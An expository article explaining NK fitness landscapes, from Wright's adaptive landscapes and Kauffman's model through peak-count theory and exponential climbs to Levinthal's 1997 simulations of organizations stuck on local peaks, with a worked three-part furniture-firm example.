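# NK fitness landscapes: how organizations get stuck on local peaks, and whether self-improving AI would too

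## What an NK landscape is and how to build one

The NK model is a mathematical model of designs whose parts depend on one another. Researchers use it to study how an organization or a computer program that accepts only small improvements can get stuck with a design far worse than the best one possible, because every small change to that design would make it worse. How often this happens, and how far the design falls short of the best one, depends largely on how strongly the parts interact.

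The NK model originated in evolutionary biology in the late 1980s. Daniel Levinthal, a management scholar, applied it to firms in 1997. The question of whether firms get stuck on local peaks now also arises for AI systems that rewrite their own code and keep the changes that score better.

### Wright's landscape

The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the landscape picture in 1932, in a paper for the Sixth International Congress of Genetics. He pictured each possible combination of a species' genes as a location and its adaptive value as the height of the ground there. He estimated that these combinations far outnumber the particles in the universe, so a population can occupy only a tiny part of the landscape at any time. Wright wrote that "selection will easily carry the species to the nearest peak" (quoted in Pigliucci 2008, *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes*), but any number of higher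 peaks may lie across a valley. To reach one, the species would first have to become less fit, and natural selection works against that.

Wright's solution was that a species splits into small local groups. Chance can carry a small group downhill and then to the foot of a higher peak, from which its descendants spread. More than seventy years later, Pigliucci reports, biologists still had not settled how likely this is. Pigliucci also doubts that local peaks are a problem for evolution, since a population that is good enough to survive doesn't need a higher one. The objection seems weaker for firms and engineers, because they usually want more than survival.

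A landscape can have several peaks only if genes interact. Biologists call this interaction epistasis. The more general term is interdependence, which means that the effect of changing one part depends on the state of other parts. Altenberg (1997), in *NK Fitness Landscapes*, credits Wright with linking interactions among genes to the many places where a population can come to rest. But Wright's picture did not show how rugged a landscape becomes with a given amount of interdependence.

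### The recipe

Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, worked with several co-authors to fill that gap. *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes* (Kauffman and Levin, 1987) covers the extreme case, in which every design receives a random score unrelated to the scores of similar designs. *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes* (Kauffman and Weinberger, 1989) presents a family of landscapes with an adjustable amount of interdependence and uses it to study how antibodies improve during an immune response. Kauffman and Weinberger tuned the model until its climbs took the six to eight mutations that experimenters had observed, and concluded that each amino acid in the relevant region of an antibody depends on about 40 others.

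A design in the model is a string of N parts. In the simplest version each part has two possible states, 0 and 1, which gives 2^N designs. Each part makes a contribution to the whole, and that contribution depends on the part's own state and on the states of K other parts, where K can be anything from 0 to N − 1. The K + 1 states involved can combine in 2^(K+1) ways. The modeller therefore writes a contribution table for each part, with one entry for each combination, and fills it with random numbers between 0 and 1. The fitness of a design is the mean of its N contributions:

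F = (c1 + c2 + … + cN) / N

Building the landscape also requires choosing which K other parts affect each part. They can be the nearest ones along the string or a random selection, and Kauffman and Weinberger found that the choice made little difference to the landscape's basic structure. The tables grow quickly with K. Altenberg estimates that storing them for N = 32 and K = 22 takes a gigabyte.

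Filling the tables at random is the model's biggest assumption. Kauffman and Weinberger justify it by supposing that the interactions in a complex system are so intricate that random numbers can reproduce their statistical features. No single NK landscape therefore represents a particular organism or firm, so modellers generate many landscapes with the same N and K and look for what they have in common. The results would be misleading if real interactions had an order that random tables lack.

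*A Study of NK Landscapes' Basins and Local Optima Networks* (Ochoa, Tomassini and colleagues, 2008) defines a landscape as a set of designs, a rule that assigns neighbours to each design, and a fitness function that scores the designs. Usually, two designs are neighbours if they differ in exactly one part, so every design has N neighbours and each step changes one part.

### A landscape with three parts

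An invented furniture maker has three choices to make (N = 3). Part 1 is the product, which can be standard (0) or made to order (1). Part 2 is the workforce, which can be semi-skilled workers (0) or craftsmen (1). Part 3 is the sales channel, which can be large retailers (0) or the firm's own showroom (1). Each part's contribution also depends on one other part (K = 1): the product's on the workforce, the workforce's on the sales channel, and the sales channel's on the product. Each part's table therefore has four entries. The numbers below are chosen for illustration, whereas the model would draw them at random.

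| Own state, other part's state | c1 (part 1, part 2) | c2 (part 2, part 3) | c3 (part 3, part 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 0, 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 1, 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1, 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The score of the design 110 (made to order, craftsmen, retailers) is the mean of its three contributions. Parts 1 and 2 are both in state 1, so c1 is 0.9. Part 2 is in state 1 and part 3 is in state 0, so c2 is 0.1. Part 3 is in state 0 and part 1 is in state 1, so c3 is 0.4. The mean is 0.47. The same procedure gives the other seven scores.

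| Design | c1 | c2 | c3 | Fitness | Best improving step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.70 | none |
| 001 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.37 | to 000 |
| 010 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.37 | to 000 |
| 011 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.40 | to 111 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.43 | to 000 |
| 101 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.40 | to 111 |
| 110 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.47 | to 111 |
| 111 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.80 | none |

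Because the firm's choices are interdependent, switching from standard pieces to made-to-order ones can help or hurt, depending on the rest of the design. Starting from 000, the switch lowers both c1 and c3, and fitness drops from 0.70 to 0.43. Starting from 011, where the firm already has craftsmen and a showroom, the same switch raises both contributions, and fitness doubles from 0.40 to 0.80.

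Local search, or hill climbing, means trying designs one step away and moving only if the score rises. It ends at a local peak, a design whose neighbours all score lower. This landscape has two local peaks, 111 and 000. The neighbours of 111 score 0.47, 0.40 and 0.40, and no design scores higher than 111, so it is also the global peak. The neighbours of 000, the mass producer's design, score 0.43, 0.37 and 0.37, all below its own score of 0.70.

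Changing two parts at once would not help the firm either. The two-part changes from 000 lead to 011, 101 and 110, which score 0.40, 0.40 and 0.47. The firm could try all six designs within two changes of its own, find each much worse, and reasonably conclude that it had the best design available. The only better design, 111, requires it to replace the product, the workforce and the sales channel together.

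Where a local search ends depends on where it starts. A peak's basin of attraction is the set of starting designs from which local search reaches it. With steepest climbing, which always moves to the best neighbour, searches from 001, 010 and 100 end at 000, while searches from 011, 101 and 110 end at 111. Each basin also includes its peak, so each holds four of the eight designs. *Complex-network analysis of combinatorial spaces* (2012) notes that when basins are defined this way, every design in an NK landscape belongs to exactly one basin, provided that neighbours never tie.

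Instead of steepest climbing, Kauffman and Weinberger mostly used a rule in which each step goes to a randomly chosen neighbour that scores higher. Under this rule, the same start can lead to different peaks. From 100, for example, both 000 and 110 are improvements, so half the climbs end at 000 and the other half go through 110 to 111. Averaged over the eight possible starts, random uphill steps reach the global peak about 69% of the time in this example, compared with 50% for steepest climbing. Steepest climbing does worse because taking the largest immediate gain leads designs such as 100 to the lower peak.

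The lower peak is a fairly good design, with a fitness of 0.70 compared with an average of 0.49 across the eight designs. A firm there is still an eighth below the fitness of the best design, but it can't learn this from local search.

Whether 000 is a peak also depends on what counts as a step. If the firm could change all three parts in one move, 000 would have the higher-scoring 111 as a neighbour and would no longer be a peak, even though no score had changed. Altenberg argues that a different way of producing variants effectively defines a different landscape. Kauffman and Levin illustrate this with the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. A route has different neighbours if a step swaps two cities than if it exchanges four, but the routes and their lengths are the same in both cases.

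### From one peak to unrelated scores

When K is at its minimum of 0, each part's contribution depends only on its own state. Every part then has a better state whatever the others are doing, and the best design comes from choosing that state for each part separately (Chen and Tang, 2025, *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model*). The landscape has one peak, and every uphill step leads towards it, because switching any part from its worse state to its better one raises fitness. Neighbouring designs have similar fitness, because a single change affects only one of the N contributions and can move fitness by at most 1/N. Kauffman and Weinberger call this a "Fujiyama" landscape.

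When K = N − 1, every contribution depends on every part. Changing any one part means using a new row in all N tables, so the new score is unrelated to the old one, and finding a good design doesn't help find others next to it. In a three-part example from Kauffman and Weinberger with K = 2, going from 000 to 001 changes the three contributions from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Their landscape has peaks at 100 (0.83) and 111 (0.70), and changing two parts at once would be enough to get from the lower peak to the higher one. Physicists know the K = N − 1 case as the random energy model, and Kauffman and Weinberger call its terrain "badlands".

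Between the extremes, one change redraws K + 1 of the contributions on average and leaves the other N − K − 1 alone. The correlation between the scores of neighbours is therefore (N − K − 1)/N, which agrees with Altenberg's formula for randomly chosen interactions. With ten parts, it is 0.9 at K = 0, 0.5 at K = 4, and zero at K = 9. As K rises, the parts also conflict more often, because a change that improves one part's contribution lowers another's and no setting is best for all of them. Ruggedness refers to both the weaker correlation between neighbouring scores and the larger number of local peaks.

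### Why the drawing of hills misleads

Most people first see a fitness landscape drawn as hills and valleys in three dimensions, partly because of Wright's 1932 paper. Its first figure accurately showed gene combinations as the corners of cubes and their higher-dimensional relatives. The largest had 32 combinations, each one step away from five others and two steps away from ten. That takes five dimensions, plus a sixth for fitness, and Wright estimated that a real species would need about 9,000. The second figure was a flat contour map, and it became the popular picture. Edward East, Wright's mentor and the organizer of the congress, had worried that biologists would not follow the argument without pictures.

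Wright's map shows continuous ground, but there is nothing between one design and the next. Pigliucci also points out that no measure of distance allows gene combinations to lie side by side on a plane, as the map requires. The furniture maker's eight designs show the problem when their scores are plotted in a row in numerical order, from 000 to 111. The design 100, which scores 0.43, is not a peak, because 000 is one step away and scores 0.70. In the row it looks like one, because it stands between 011 and 101, which both score 0.40. The row also puts 011 next to 100, although they differ in every part. The eight designs are actually the corners of a cube, and drawing fitness as height above it would take a fourth dimension.

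A drawing also doesn't show that a landscape can change. Kauffman and Levin warn that a real landscape changes with the environment, and that one organism's fitness can depend on what other organisms are doing. The basic NK model leaves out both effects.

The number of directions may matter most. A walker on a hilltop can look around and see that the ground falls away on every side. A design with 100 two-state parts has 100 neighbours, and it is a peak only if every one of them is worse. Kauffman and Levin's example, a genome of 100,000 DNA letters, has 300,000 neighbours. Wright conceded in a 1931 letter to the statistician Ronald Fisher that more dimensions improve the chance of a continuously upward path, yet in 1988 he still saw no reason to alter the diagrams. A stronger challenge came in the late 1990s, when the biologist Sergey Gavrilets used methods from the physics of percolation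 to show that evolution behaves very differently when there are many dimensions. Pigliucci takes this to mean that the problem of crossing valleys may disappear. But extra directions don't guarantee a way up. On the fully random landscapes that Kauffman and Levin analysed, the number of local peaks grows almost as fast as the number of designs.

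## What theory shows about peaks and climbs, 1987 to the present

The most rugged case, K = N − 1, is also the easiest to analyse, because every design's score is an independent random draw. A peak has the best of N + 1 random scores, its own and those of its N neighbours. Each of those N + 1 designs is equally likely to come first, so the probability that a given design is a peak is 1/(N + 1). There are 2^N designs, and Kauffman and Levin therefore expect this many peaks:

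2^N / (N + 1)

For N = 10 the formula gives 1,024/11, or about 93 peaks, and for N = 20 it gives about 50,000. The result holds for any continuous distribution of scores, since only their ranking matters.

A peak on such a landscape usually ranks high. With N = 10, a design that beats half of all designs has about one chance in a thousand of being a peak, because all ten of its neighbours would have to be in the lower half. A design that beats 90% of all designs has a 35% chance. The average peak beats about 92% of all designs, but only one of the 93 peaks is the best design.

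### Short climbs and longer waits

Suppose a search tries neighbours in random order and moves to the first one that scores higher. If it starts from the worst design, every neighbour is better. The first move lands on average halfway up the ranking, where only about half of the new neighbours are better. Each later move covers on average half of the remaining distance, so about a quarter of the neighbours are better after the second move and an eighth after the third. The climb is likely to end once the expected number of better neighbours falls below one.

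Kauffman and Levin use this halving to put an upper limit of about log2 N on the average number of steps, which is fewer than seven for N = 100. Altenberg's closer approximation, ln(N − 1), gives 4.6. Steepest climbing takes fewer than two steps on average, because the best of 100 random neighbours is already near the top of the ranking.

The halving also makes each improvement harder to find. A search needs two trials on average to find a better neighbour when half of them are better, four when a quarter are, and eight when an eighth are, so the wait roughly doubles with every success. Even so, the search gets stuck on a local peak after only about N trials in total.

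A climb can also reach only a tiny share of the landscape's peaks. Kauffman and Levin estimate how many are reachable from the worst design by multiplying the number of uphill options at each step. For 64 two-state parts, their method gives at most about two million reachable peaks, out of roughly 3 × 10^17. Most of the branching happens early, when there are many ways to improve. They expected technology to follow the same pattern and gave the example of the bicycle, which was easy to improve in many ways when the first crude machines appeared but later became hard to improve at all.

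### How the peaks change with K

No derivation this simple exists for values of K between the extremes, so researchers have counted peaks by computer. Ochoa and colleagues generated 30 landscapes with N = 16 for each of several values of K, and examined all 65,536 designs on each landscape.

| K | Mean number of peaks | Share of designs that are peaks | Mean number of links between two peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
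| 2 | 33 | 0.05% | 1.54 |
| 4 | 178 | 0.27% | 1.60 |
| 6 | 460 | 0.70% | 1.75 |
| 8 | 890 | 1.4% | 1.88 |
| 10 | 1,470 | 2.2% | 2.00 |
| 15 | 3,868 | 5.9% | 2.58 |

The number of local peaks at K = 15 is close to the 3,855 that the formula gives. Most of the increase comes at high K, but even at K = 2 there are 33 local peaks on average.

The last column comes from what Ochoa and colleagues call a local optima network. Each peak is a node, and two peaks are linked if some design in one peak's basin of attraction is a single step from a design in the other's. On average, two peaks are only two or three links apart. *Complex-network analysis of combinatorial spaces* adds that the average path from the other peaks to the global peak lengthens steadily as K rises. These distances probably make escape look easier than it is, because they don't account for how far fitness must fall before the search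 reaches the border between the basins.

Higher peaks tend to have much larger basins, so a climb from a random start is more likely to end on a good peak than a random pick among the peaks would be. The global peak usually has one of the largest basins, but its share of the landscape shrinks quickly as K rises, because the starting designs are divided among many more peaks.

Reia and Fontanari (2016), in *Effect of group organization on the performance of cooperative processes*, describe a single landscape with N = 16 and K = 5 that has 296 peaks, including the global one. The average fitness of the local peaks is 81% of the global peak's, while the average over all designs is 60%. Moving from an average design to an average local peak therefore achieves only about half of the possible improvement.

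The average design on an NK landscape scores about 0.5, so these percentages imply scores in this case of about 0.83 for the global peak and 0.68 for the average local peak. On a smooth landscape, where K = 0, each part takes the better of two random contributions, and the single peak averages 0.67. Interdependence makes a much better design possible, but the average local peak is hardly any higher than the peak of a smooth landscape.

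### The complexity catastrophe

As K approaches N − 1, the peaks get lower. In the extreme case, which Kauffman called the "complexity catastrophe", the peaks that local search can reach fall towards the average fitness of all designs as N and K grow together.

Averaging causes this. The more random contributions go into a design's mean, the closer its fitness tends to be to 0.5, and the spread of fitness across designs shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. A larger N also gives each design more neighbours, but the expected best of N + 1 scores rises too slowly to offset the shrinking spread. With K = N − 1, the average peak scores about 0.64 for N = 10, 0.57 for N = 100 and 0.53 for N = 1,000. A peak at N = 1,000 scores higher than about 99.9% of all designs but only slightly higher than a typical one, because nearly all designs score close to 0.5.

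Kauffman and Levin found a similar decline in simulated networks of genes that regulate one another. They changed half of the regulatory connections at a time and kept the best network in each generation. After 100 generations, average fitness was 0.88 for networks of 20 genes, 0.77 for 50 genes and 0.67 for 100 genes.

The catastrophe requires more than a large N. Altenberg reports an approximation for the average height of peaks when K is large:

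μ + σ √(2 ln(K + 1) / (K + 1))

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the random contributions, 0.5 and 0.29 in the standard model. N does not appear in the formula, so a design can grow to thousands of parts without its peaks getting lower, provided each part still depends on only a few others. The pattern of dependence can also raise the peaks. In a model of Altenberg's own, a genome grew one gene at a time and kept a new gene only if it raised fitness. The resulting peaks were several standard deviations above the fitness levels typical of random landscapes with the same interactions. As fitness rose, selection increasingly favoured genes that affected few functions.

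### Long jumps and wider search

A long jump, which changes many parts at once, seems to offer a way off a low peak. Kauffman and Levin compare it to travelling in the Alps, where the altitude one metre away is almost the same but the altitude 50 kilometres away could be anything. If a jump is long enough, any landscape behaves like a random one.

Jumping to distant designs helps at the start. Half of all designs are better than an average one, and distant designs include much larger improvements than neighbours, whose scores are close to the current one. Each success then halves the share of designs that are still better, so the expected wait doubles. After G trials, the search has found about log2 G improvements. The first ten take about a thousand trials, and the next ten take about a million. A local peak never stops this search completely, but the waits soon become so long that the search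 is practically stuck.

Kauffman and Levin tested step sizes on the travelling salesman problem. When each step swapped one pair of cities, the search improved quickly but stalled after about 60 improvements. With two or three swaps per step, it kept improving for longer. Four swaps did worse than three, and completely rearranging the route did worse still. They attributed this to long jumps abandoning the good hill the search had already found. They expected an efficient search to jump first, then climb locally, and then wait for a rare jump to the side of a higher hill.

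Checking every design within a few changes avoids relying on luck, but the number of trials grows quickly. With N = 100 there are 100 designs one change away, 5,050 within two changes and 166,750 within three. Wider search leaves fewer peaks. On a fully random landscape with N = 10, the expected number falls from 93 to 18 if the search can change two parts at once, and to about 6 if it can change three. The remaining peaks are only modestly higher on average. With N = 100 and K = 99, a design that beats everything within one change scores about 0.57 on average, and one that beats everything within three changes scores about 0.63. Confirming the second kind of peak takes more than 1,600 times as many trials.

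These figures assume blind search. Someone who knows which parts interact can test the combinations that matter and ignore the rest.

### When finding the best design is hard

How much that knowledge helps depends on the pattern of interactions. Suppose that a designer has all the contribution tables and wants to compute the global peak. With K = 0 this is trivial. Altenberg lists what mathematicians proved in the 1990s about the other cases:

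- If each part depends on the K parts next to it, a method called dynamic programming finds the best design in a number of steps proportional to 2^K × N. It works along the string and remembers the best solution so far for each possible state of the last few parts.
- If the K other parts can be anywhere and K = 1, the time needed is still polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of N.
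- If they can be anywhere and K is 2 or more, the problem is NP-complete. All known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case, and a fast one would also solve thousands of other problems that have resisted every attempt.

Reia and Fontanari are too broad in describing the problem as NP-complete for any K above 0. *Analysis of Estimation of Distribution Algorithms and Genetic Algorithms on NK Landscapes* (2008) notes that a fast approximate method exists even for the hard cases, but with K = 2 the method guarantees only a design at least one-eighth as fit as the best one.

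The contrast between nearby and scattered interactions is surprising, because the two kinds of landscape look much alike to a hill climber. *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues, 2017) shows that, for large K, the number of peaks grows with N at a different rate when interactions are scattered than when they are adjacent or confined to separate blocks. Kauffman and Weinberger's view that the choice makes little difference was therefore too simple. Yet in the standard model all these patterns give exactly the same correlation between neighbouring scores, so that correlation is an incomplete measure of ruggedness.

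Separate blocks show most clearly why the pattern of interactions matters. Suppose 16 parts form four blocks of four, and each part depends only on the other three in its block (K = 3). Each block is then a small random landscape with an average of 16/5 = 3.2 peaks. Every combination of block peaks is a peak of the whole landscape, so the whole landscape has about 105 peaks on average. A hill climber would probably get stuck on one of the lower peaks, but a designer who knows the blocks can find the global peak by trying all 16 versions of each block, 64 trials in total.

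### When even a local peak is out of reach

Besides stopping too soon, local search can fail by taking exponentially long to reach any peak at all. Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026) describe this less familiar failure in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*. It happens on certain landscapes that have more order than fully random ones. On a fully random landscape, peaks are so common that every climb soon reaches one.

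Biologists had long assumed that a population in a constant environment soon reaches a local peak. Artem Kaznatcheev, a computer scientist, challenged this by constructing biologically plausible landscapes on which it would take far too long. Cohen, Cooper and colleagues (2019), in *Steepest ascent can be exponential in bounded treewidth problems*, give a simplified version. It begins with two parts, and steepest climbing goes from 00 to 10 to 11. With two more parts, the climb becomes

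0000 → 1000 → 1100 → 1110 → 1111 → 0111 → 0011

The first two parts change to 11 as before. The two new parts then switch on one at a time, which reverses what is best for the first two, so they must change back to 00. Each further pair has the same effect, turning a climb of T steps into one of 2T + 2. The climb takes 2 steps with two parts, 6 with four and 14 with six. With 100 parts it takes about 2.3 × 10^15 steps, or about 70 million years at one step per second.

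This landscape has only one peak, which differs from the starting design in two parts. In the four-part version, each step from 0000 to 0010 to 0011 raises fitness. Steepest climbing misses this short route because a different first step raises fitness more.

How quickly a climb reaches the peak can depend on the rule for choosing steps. In *When is local search both effective and efficient?*, Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez (2024) study landscapes whose parts can be ordered so that the best state of each part depends only on earlier parts. Each of these landscapes has a single peak. Random uphill steps find it quickly on all of them, while steepest climbing can take exponentially long on some. However, random uphill steps are also slow on some other single-peaked landscapes.

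Long climbs don't require complicated interactions. Kaznatcheev, Cohen and Jeavons (2019), in *Representing Fitness Landscapes by Valued Constraints*, consider two-state parts that interact only in pairs. If the network of interactions is a tree, with no loops, no climb can take more than N(N + 1)/2 steps, which is 5,050 for N = 100. With loops, climbs can be exponentially long. *Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents* (2026) gives a landscape with 4n + 1 parts and a climb of 10 × 2^n − 9 steps, so 41 parts allow a climb of 10,231 steps. Not every climb on that landscape has to be this long.

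Kaznatcheev and Volgering go further, with a landscape on which every uphill route from a certain starting design is exponentially long. No rule that accepts only improvements can reach a peak quickly from there. Each contribution to fitness depends on at most three parts, and the interactions form a narrow chain of small groups. On chains like this, a method that uses information about which parts interact can find the global peak in polynomial time. When pairwise interactions can form any pattern, most researchers expect that no fast method of any kind can always find even a local peak.

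These are all worst cases, with weights chosen to make the climb long. They prove that such landscapes exist but don't show how common they are. Kaznatcheev and colleagues treat the frequent success of local search in practice as still unexplained.

A search on one of these landscapes keeps finding improvements, because every design on an uphill route except the last has at least one better neighbour. If a design has 100 two-state parts, the searcher can find a better one within 100 trials, however long the climb has already lasted. Kaznatcheev and colleagues call this open-ended evolution. The improvements must be tiny on average, since the whole climb has to fit between the lowest and highest scores. If fitness runs from 0 to 1, a climb of 2.3 × 10^15 steps gains less than 10^−15 per step on average. Even a slight measurement error could easily make such a climb look like a local peak.

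## Levinthal's 1997 model of organizations that stall

Before 1997, organization theorists disagreed about how industries change. Some thought organizations adapt: managers notice a problem, search for a better practice and adopt it. Others thought established organizations rarely change anything important, so an industry changes mainly when old organizations die and different ones take their place. *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (Levinthal, 1997) used the NK model to study both processes at once. The organizations in the model take every improvement they find, yet many end up looking as if they couldn't change.

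### Adapt or be replaced

In 1977 the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman founded population ecology, which explains change by the death and replacement of organizations. In 1984 they proposed a reason why so many organizations are inert. Customers and investors prefer organizations that perform reliably, and reliable performance comes from routines that are hard to change. Selection therefore favours inertia, even though an inert organization is in trouble once its environment changes.

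Inertia theorists distinguished an organization's core from its periphery. Martignoni, Keil and Lang (2020), in *Focus in Searching Core-Periphery Structures*, use the airline Ryanair as an example. Its low fares belong to the core because they influence the route plan, the fleet and much else, while the low commissions it offers travel agencies are peripheral. Inertia theorists expected core changes to threaten survival because they force adjustments in many other choices. Some of the studies that Martignoni and colleagues review found that core changes hurt performance and survival, but others found little or no effect, and a few found an improvement.

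Many economists trusted selection for a different reason. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that theorists could treat firms as if they made the best possible decisions, because the market would eliminate those that didn't. Frenken, Marengo and Valente (1999), in *Interdependencies, nearly-decomposability and adaptation*, call this faith in selection casual. The market acts on whole firms, so an inefficient component can survive as long as it is tightly linked to components that work well.

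In *Organizational Learning* (1988), Barbara Levitt and James March described the competency trap, in which an organization stays with a practice it has become good at although a better one exists. Suppose a firm's familiar practice scores 70 after years of use. A new practice would score 60 at first and 90 once the staff had mastered it. A manager who tries the new practice briefly sees the score fall to 60 and goes back to the old one, and the firm then becomes even better at the old practice. Levinthal and March developed this argument in 1993 and called such learning myopic, because organizations learn most from what is close to them in time and place.

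Kauffman and William Macready extended the rugged landscape model from biology to technology and firms in *Technological Evolution and Adaptive Organizations* (1995), which Frenken and colleagues list among the first papers of this kind. When the model is applied to an organization, genes represent its practices, a mutation represents a change of practice, and fitness represents performance.

### How the model works

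In Levinthal's model, a design is an organization's form, and its parts are called attributes. Each attribute has two states, which can stand for the absence or presence of a practice, or for a low or high level of it. Levinthal builds the landscape using Kauffman's method.

Marios Bisilkas (2010), in *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes: Competitive Strategies in the Presence of a Common Objective*, rebuilt the basic version of Levinthal's model and compared the results with Levinthal's. Each organization has ten attributes (N = 10), which gives 1,024 possible forms, and K is 0, 1 or 5. Each simulation starts with 100 organizations whose forms are random, so they occupy about 95 different forms on average. All of them are on the same landscape and differ only in where they start.

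An organization can change by local search, altering one attribute at a time, or by a long jump. *Decision Making on Fitness Landscapes* (2016) gives Kauffman's rule for the jump, in which the organization tries a random new form and adopts it only if it is fitter than the old one.

Selection also makes less fit organizations more likely to disappear, so the population's average fitness can rise even if no survivor changes. The environment can shift too, which alters the fitness of the forms while organizations keep their existing attributes. A form that used to be a peak may then have low fitness.

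### Many forms in one environment

The table gives Bisilkas's averages over 100 landscapes for each value of K. In these runs, organizations don't die or affect one another.

| K | Forms in use at the end, local search | Attributes in which two organizations differ, local search | Forms in use at the end, long jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.49 |
| 1 | 4.48 | 2.48 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 25.1 | 4.96 | 13.2 |

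With K = 0 and local search, the roughly 95 founding forms always converge on one, the landscape's single peak. With K = 5, about 25 forms remain, even though every organization faces the same environment and has taken every improvement it could find. An observer of such an industry would therefore be wrong to attribute the variety to 25 market niches, or to organizations too inert to copy the best.

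The middle columns also show how much the final forms differ. Two random strings of ten attributes differ in five places on average. At K = 5 the final forms differ in 4.96 places on average, so climbing has hardly made the organizations more alike. At K = 1 they differ in about half as many, which fits Kauffman's finding that peaks on landscapes with little interdependence share many attributes.

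An organization's form at founding has a lasting effect because it determines which peaks are within reach. On a smooth landscape with ten attributes, a random founder differs from the best form in five attributes on average and changes all five, so it ends up identical to organizations that started elsewhere. On a fully random landscape, Altenberg's approximation implies that a climb ends after only two or three changes, even from the worst possible start, which leaves seven or eight of the ten founding attributes unchanged. Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that organizations continue to bear the marks of the period in which they were founded, and Levinthal's model produces such marks without any tradition or vested interest to preserve them.

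Levinthal writes that an organization's starting position, its founding form, influences which peak it discovers. Random uphill steps from the same start can still lead to different peaks.

The long-jump figures are harder to interpret. Organizations that can jump to any form will eventually find the best one, so all 100 should end up with the same form if the search lasts long enough. If the search stops earlier, K should still make no difference, because the success of a purely random jump depends only on how the forms rank. The averages of 1.49 forms at K = 0 and 13.2 at K = 5 therefore suggest that the runs differed in length or that the jumps were not purely random. The local-search figures are more trustworthy, since they follow the pattern theory predicts.

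### Selection during the climb

Levinthal found that once organizations have reached their peaks, selection removes more of those on low peaks, which concentrates the population on fewer and better forms. But selection can only preserve forms that some organization has already reached. Newcomers that copy the survivors spread forms already in use, while newcomers with random forms can start in other basins of attraction and may discover better peaks.

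The timing of selection also matters. If eight furniture makers start with one at each design in the earlier example, and all use steepest climbing, four end at 111 with a fitness of 0.80 and four at 000 with 0.70. A market that then eliminates the weaker half leaves only the best design. If the market does this before anyone moves, it removes the firms at 011 and 101, which score 0.40 but would have reached 0.80, and keeps the firm at 100, which scores 0.43 but is heading for the lower peak. Half of the survivors then end at 000.

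*Myopia of Selection* (Levinthal and Posen, 2007) uses a later NK model to study how selection acts on organizations that are still searching. Customers choose by current price and quality, and even investors have to predict future performance from past and current results. Selection is therefore effective only if an organization's performance partway through its search predicts its final performance well. In the simulations, this depended on how organizations searched. Selection errors are more likely when performance varies a lot during the search, so a population of steadier organizations can make up most of the survivors even if its long-run average performance is lower.

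This supports Hannan and Freeman's claim that selection favours reliability, although Levinthal and Posen did not build that preference into the model. It also weakens Friedman's argument, because a market can remove the worst performers every year and still eliminate firms that would have become the best.

Stronger selection doesn't necessarily help an organization leave a low peak. Frenken and colleagues point out that an organization can leave by small steps only if it survives a period of declining fitness. Weak selection may give it time to cross this valley before it is eliminated, as it would be under strong selection.

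### After the environment shifts

Organization theorists call an organization tightly coupled if its parts depend strongly on one another and loosely coupled if they don't. In the model, tight coupling is a high K. Levinthal found that tightly coupled organizations fail at high rates when the environment changes. Those that survive have often made a successful "reorientation", a change of many attributes at once. Survival is less strongly linked to successful reorientation for loosely coupled organizations, because they can adapt locally.

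A small calculation shows why. Suppose the furniture maker is at 111, with made-to-order products, craftsmen and its own showroom, when demand for handmade furniture collapses. The contribution of made-to-order products combined with craftsmen falls from 0.9 to 0.3, and the other table entries stay the same.

A second firm has the same three choices, but none affects what the others contribute (K = 0). Its made-to-order product, craftsmen and showroom contribute 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the alternatives would contribute 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6. The product's contribution falls from 0.9 to 0.3 here too.

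| | Interdependent firm (K = 1) | Independent choices (K = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness before the shift | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Fitness after the shift | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Best fitness after changing one part | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Best fitness after changing two parts | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Best fitness after changing all three parts | 0.70 | 0.63 |

Both firms lose a quarter of their fitness, and both could get back to 0.70. The firm with independent choices does so by switching to standard furniture and keeping its craftsmen and showroom. The interdependent firm is still on one of the landscape's two local peaks, but its peak, which used to be the higher one, is now lower than the mass producer's. It can improve only by replacing its product, workforce and sales channel together.

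A blind long jump is unlikely to make that change. If only one form is better than the current one, a random draw has a one in eight chance of finding it with three attributes and a one in 1,024 chance with ten. Many tightly coupled organizations would therefore fail before they found a better form, and those that happened to find one would be over-represented among the survivors.

This result is limited as advice for managers because it doesn't show that attempting a radical change improves an organization's chances of survival. It concerns successful reorientations. Under Kauffman's rule, an organization keeps a jump only if the new form is fitter, and an unsuccessful attempt does no harm. Some of the association between reorientation and survival therefore follows from the rule itself.

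In practice, trying to change is dangerous for two reasons, which Levinthal and Posen distinguish. The new form may be worse, and the process of change may disrupt the organization even if the new form is better. Inertia theorists had stressed the second risk. A tightly coupled organization may therefore be likely to fail whether or not it tries to change.

Timing may explain part of the mixed evidence on core changes. In the NK model of Martignoni and colleagues, organizations that focus on changing their core do better at first, because early changes to the core and periphery are about equally likely to succeed but core changes bring larger gains. Later, when the other choices have been adjusted to the core, changing it usually makes them fit less well, and focusing on the periphery can work better for a while. In the long run, focusing on the core works better again if core and periphery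 depend on each other. Two studies of the same organizations could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one followed them for longer.

### What Levinthal assumed

In Levinthal's simulations, neither adaptation nor selection reliably produces the best form if attributes interact strongly and organizations accept only small improvements. This refutes the general claim that one environment must lead to one efficient form. The landscapes are random, so the simulations don't show that any actual industry stalled for this reason.

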